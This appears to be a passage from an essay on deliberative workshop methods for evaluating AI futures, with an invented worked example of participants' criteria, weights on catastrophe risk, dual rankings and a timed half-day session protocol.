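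Models may be more useful for describing futures than for judging them. In *Co-Creating the Future with AI*, Persson, Amann and colleagues describe a workshop with ten managers at a Swedish municipal energy and environmental company. The managers chose trends in recycling, and ChatGPT turned these into scenarios while the managers listened to a presentation. If a participant in an AI exercise chooses health as a criterion and the scenarios don't mention it, the organiser could similarly use a model to add a paragraph on health. A person should check the addition for slant, and every participant should get the same paragraph.

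### Publishing both rankings

Organisers who require a core set of criteria should publish two rankings for each participant, one using only the criteria she chose and one with the core added. They should also publish the weight on catastrophe at which a different scenario would rank first. Readers can then see whether the core affected the result and how much that weight would have to change to alter it.

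In this invented example, the core criteria are life in poorer countries and avoiding catastrophe. Nadia and Owen judge the same three futures as before, joined by a new participant, Mei, who has listed only health (0.6) and jobs (0.4). The three participants agree on every score. For life in poorer countries, they give fast growth 60, steady adoption 60 and slow progress 40.

| Participant | First on own criteria | First with the core | Weight on catastrophe | Where first place changes |
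|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | Fast growth | Steady adoption | 0.21 | Fast growth leads below 0.14 |
| Owen | Steady adoption | Steady adoption | 0.30 | Fast growth leads below 0.16, slow progress above 0.48 |
| Mei | Steady adoption | Steady adoption | 0 | Slow progress leads above 0.36 |

Nadia's result depends on the core, and a fairly small change in her weight would reverse it. Mei gives catastrophe no weight because she cares more about people who are ill or out of work today. Even if someone persuaded her to give it some weight, steady adoption would stay first unless that weight rose above 0.36. Owen had already listed catastrophe, so the core changed nothing for him. He gives poorer countries a weight of zero because he has counted them under prosperity and health.

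For a larger group, the organisers could report how many people's first choice changed after adding the core, and how many were within 0.05 of a change. If 14 of 24 people put fast growth first on their own criteria but only six did with the core, a headline with only one of these numbers would mislead readers.

### Whether a blank page is neutral

A critic could object that all these remedies steer people, and that someone who lists catastrophe after several hints is only repeating the organisers' opinion. The evidence partly supports this, since even the order of rows in a table can influence choices. Kuo and colleagues showed half of their respondents a table with electricity bills in the bottom row, and the other half one with the income of the poorest households there. The second group was about 7 percentage points more likely to choose two of the four carbon taxes, which is more than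 half the effect of imagining 2050.

Asking people to list criteria without prompts also influences their answers. They are more likely to list whatever they saw in the news that morning, whatever the scenario describes most vividly, and whatever affects them personally. Someone who writes about jobs and forgets her health has not expressed her values more faithfully than someone who remembers both. An organiser who knows that people tend to miss about half of their objectives influences the result by deciding to say nothing.

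Even if this reply is right, some prompts are more acceptable than others. The person who writes a prompt may want a particular answer, and the prompt pushes everybody in the same direction. Without a prompt, answers depend partly on chance, such as whether someone has just read about layoffs or a pandemic, and these influences partly cancel out across a group. They don't cancel out when everybody overlooks the same thing, which is the main worry about unprecedented disasters. Prompting is therefore easiest to justify for harms that nearly everyone would miss, using the least specific prompt that works. Organisers can begin with a warning that names no particular harm and keep the answers from each stage, so that anyone can see when participants first mentioned catastrophe and after which hint.

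### A half-day protocol

A four-hour session with 24 people at four tables could combine most of these remedies to judge the three futures. Beforehand, the organisers would describe every future under the same headings and over the same period, such as up to 2100. They would build a master list of criteria from a pilot with members of the public, check it for gaps with experts and a language model, and publish their reasons for choosing the core criteria.

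| Minutes | What participants do | What the organisers keep |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | Read the three futures, in an order that differs by table, and ask for missing facts | The questions and answers |
| 20 | Write criteria alone on a blank page | The first list, in blue |
| 15 | Hear that most people miss about half, then try to double the list, using broad headings if stuck | The additions, in green |
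| 15 | Read the master list and add anything that matters to them | The additions, in red |
| 15 | Choose up to five criteria and define each in a sentence | The definitions |
| 15 | Take a break | |
| 40 | Question two specialists who disagree, then reopen their lists | New criteria and both specialists' estimates |
| 45 | Score each future on their own criteria and the two core criteria | A pessimistic and an optimistic score for each |
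| 20 | Weight their own criteria in private, then add the core | Both sets of weights |
| 30 | See both rankings, explain very low or high weights on catastrophe, and revise | The rankings before and after revision |

With seven criteria, each participant gives 42 scores, or about one a minute. For the catastrophe criterion, participants write down a probability, and the organisers convert it to a score on a scale whose endpoints everyone can see.

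Participants set their weights by swing weighting. Nadia earlier rated prosperity 100, health 60 and jobs 40, and these ratings produce the ranking on her own criteria. She keeps them and adds ratings for two criteria from the core, 60 for avoiding catastrophe and 30 for life in poorer countries. Dividing each rating by the new total of 290 gives the weights for the ranking that includes the core. Anyone who wants a veto writes down the maximum chance of catastrophe they will accept before the specialists speak, and the veto applies only to that person's ranking.

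While participants question the specialists, one member at each of two tables speaks for people born after 2050, and one member at each of the other two speaks for people living in poorer countries today. The organisers assign people to tables at random and compare the weights. Four tables are too few to measure the difference reliably, so the organisers would need to repeat the session and pool the results. A month later, they send everybody the same three futures and a blank page to see which criteria people write down without help.
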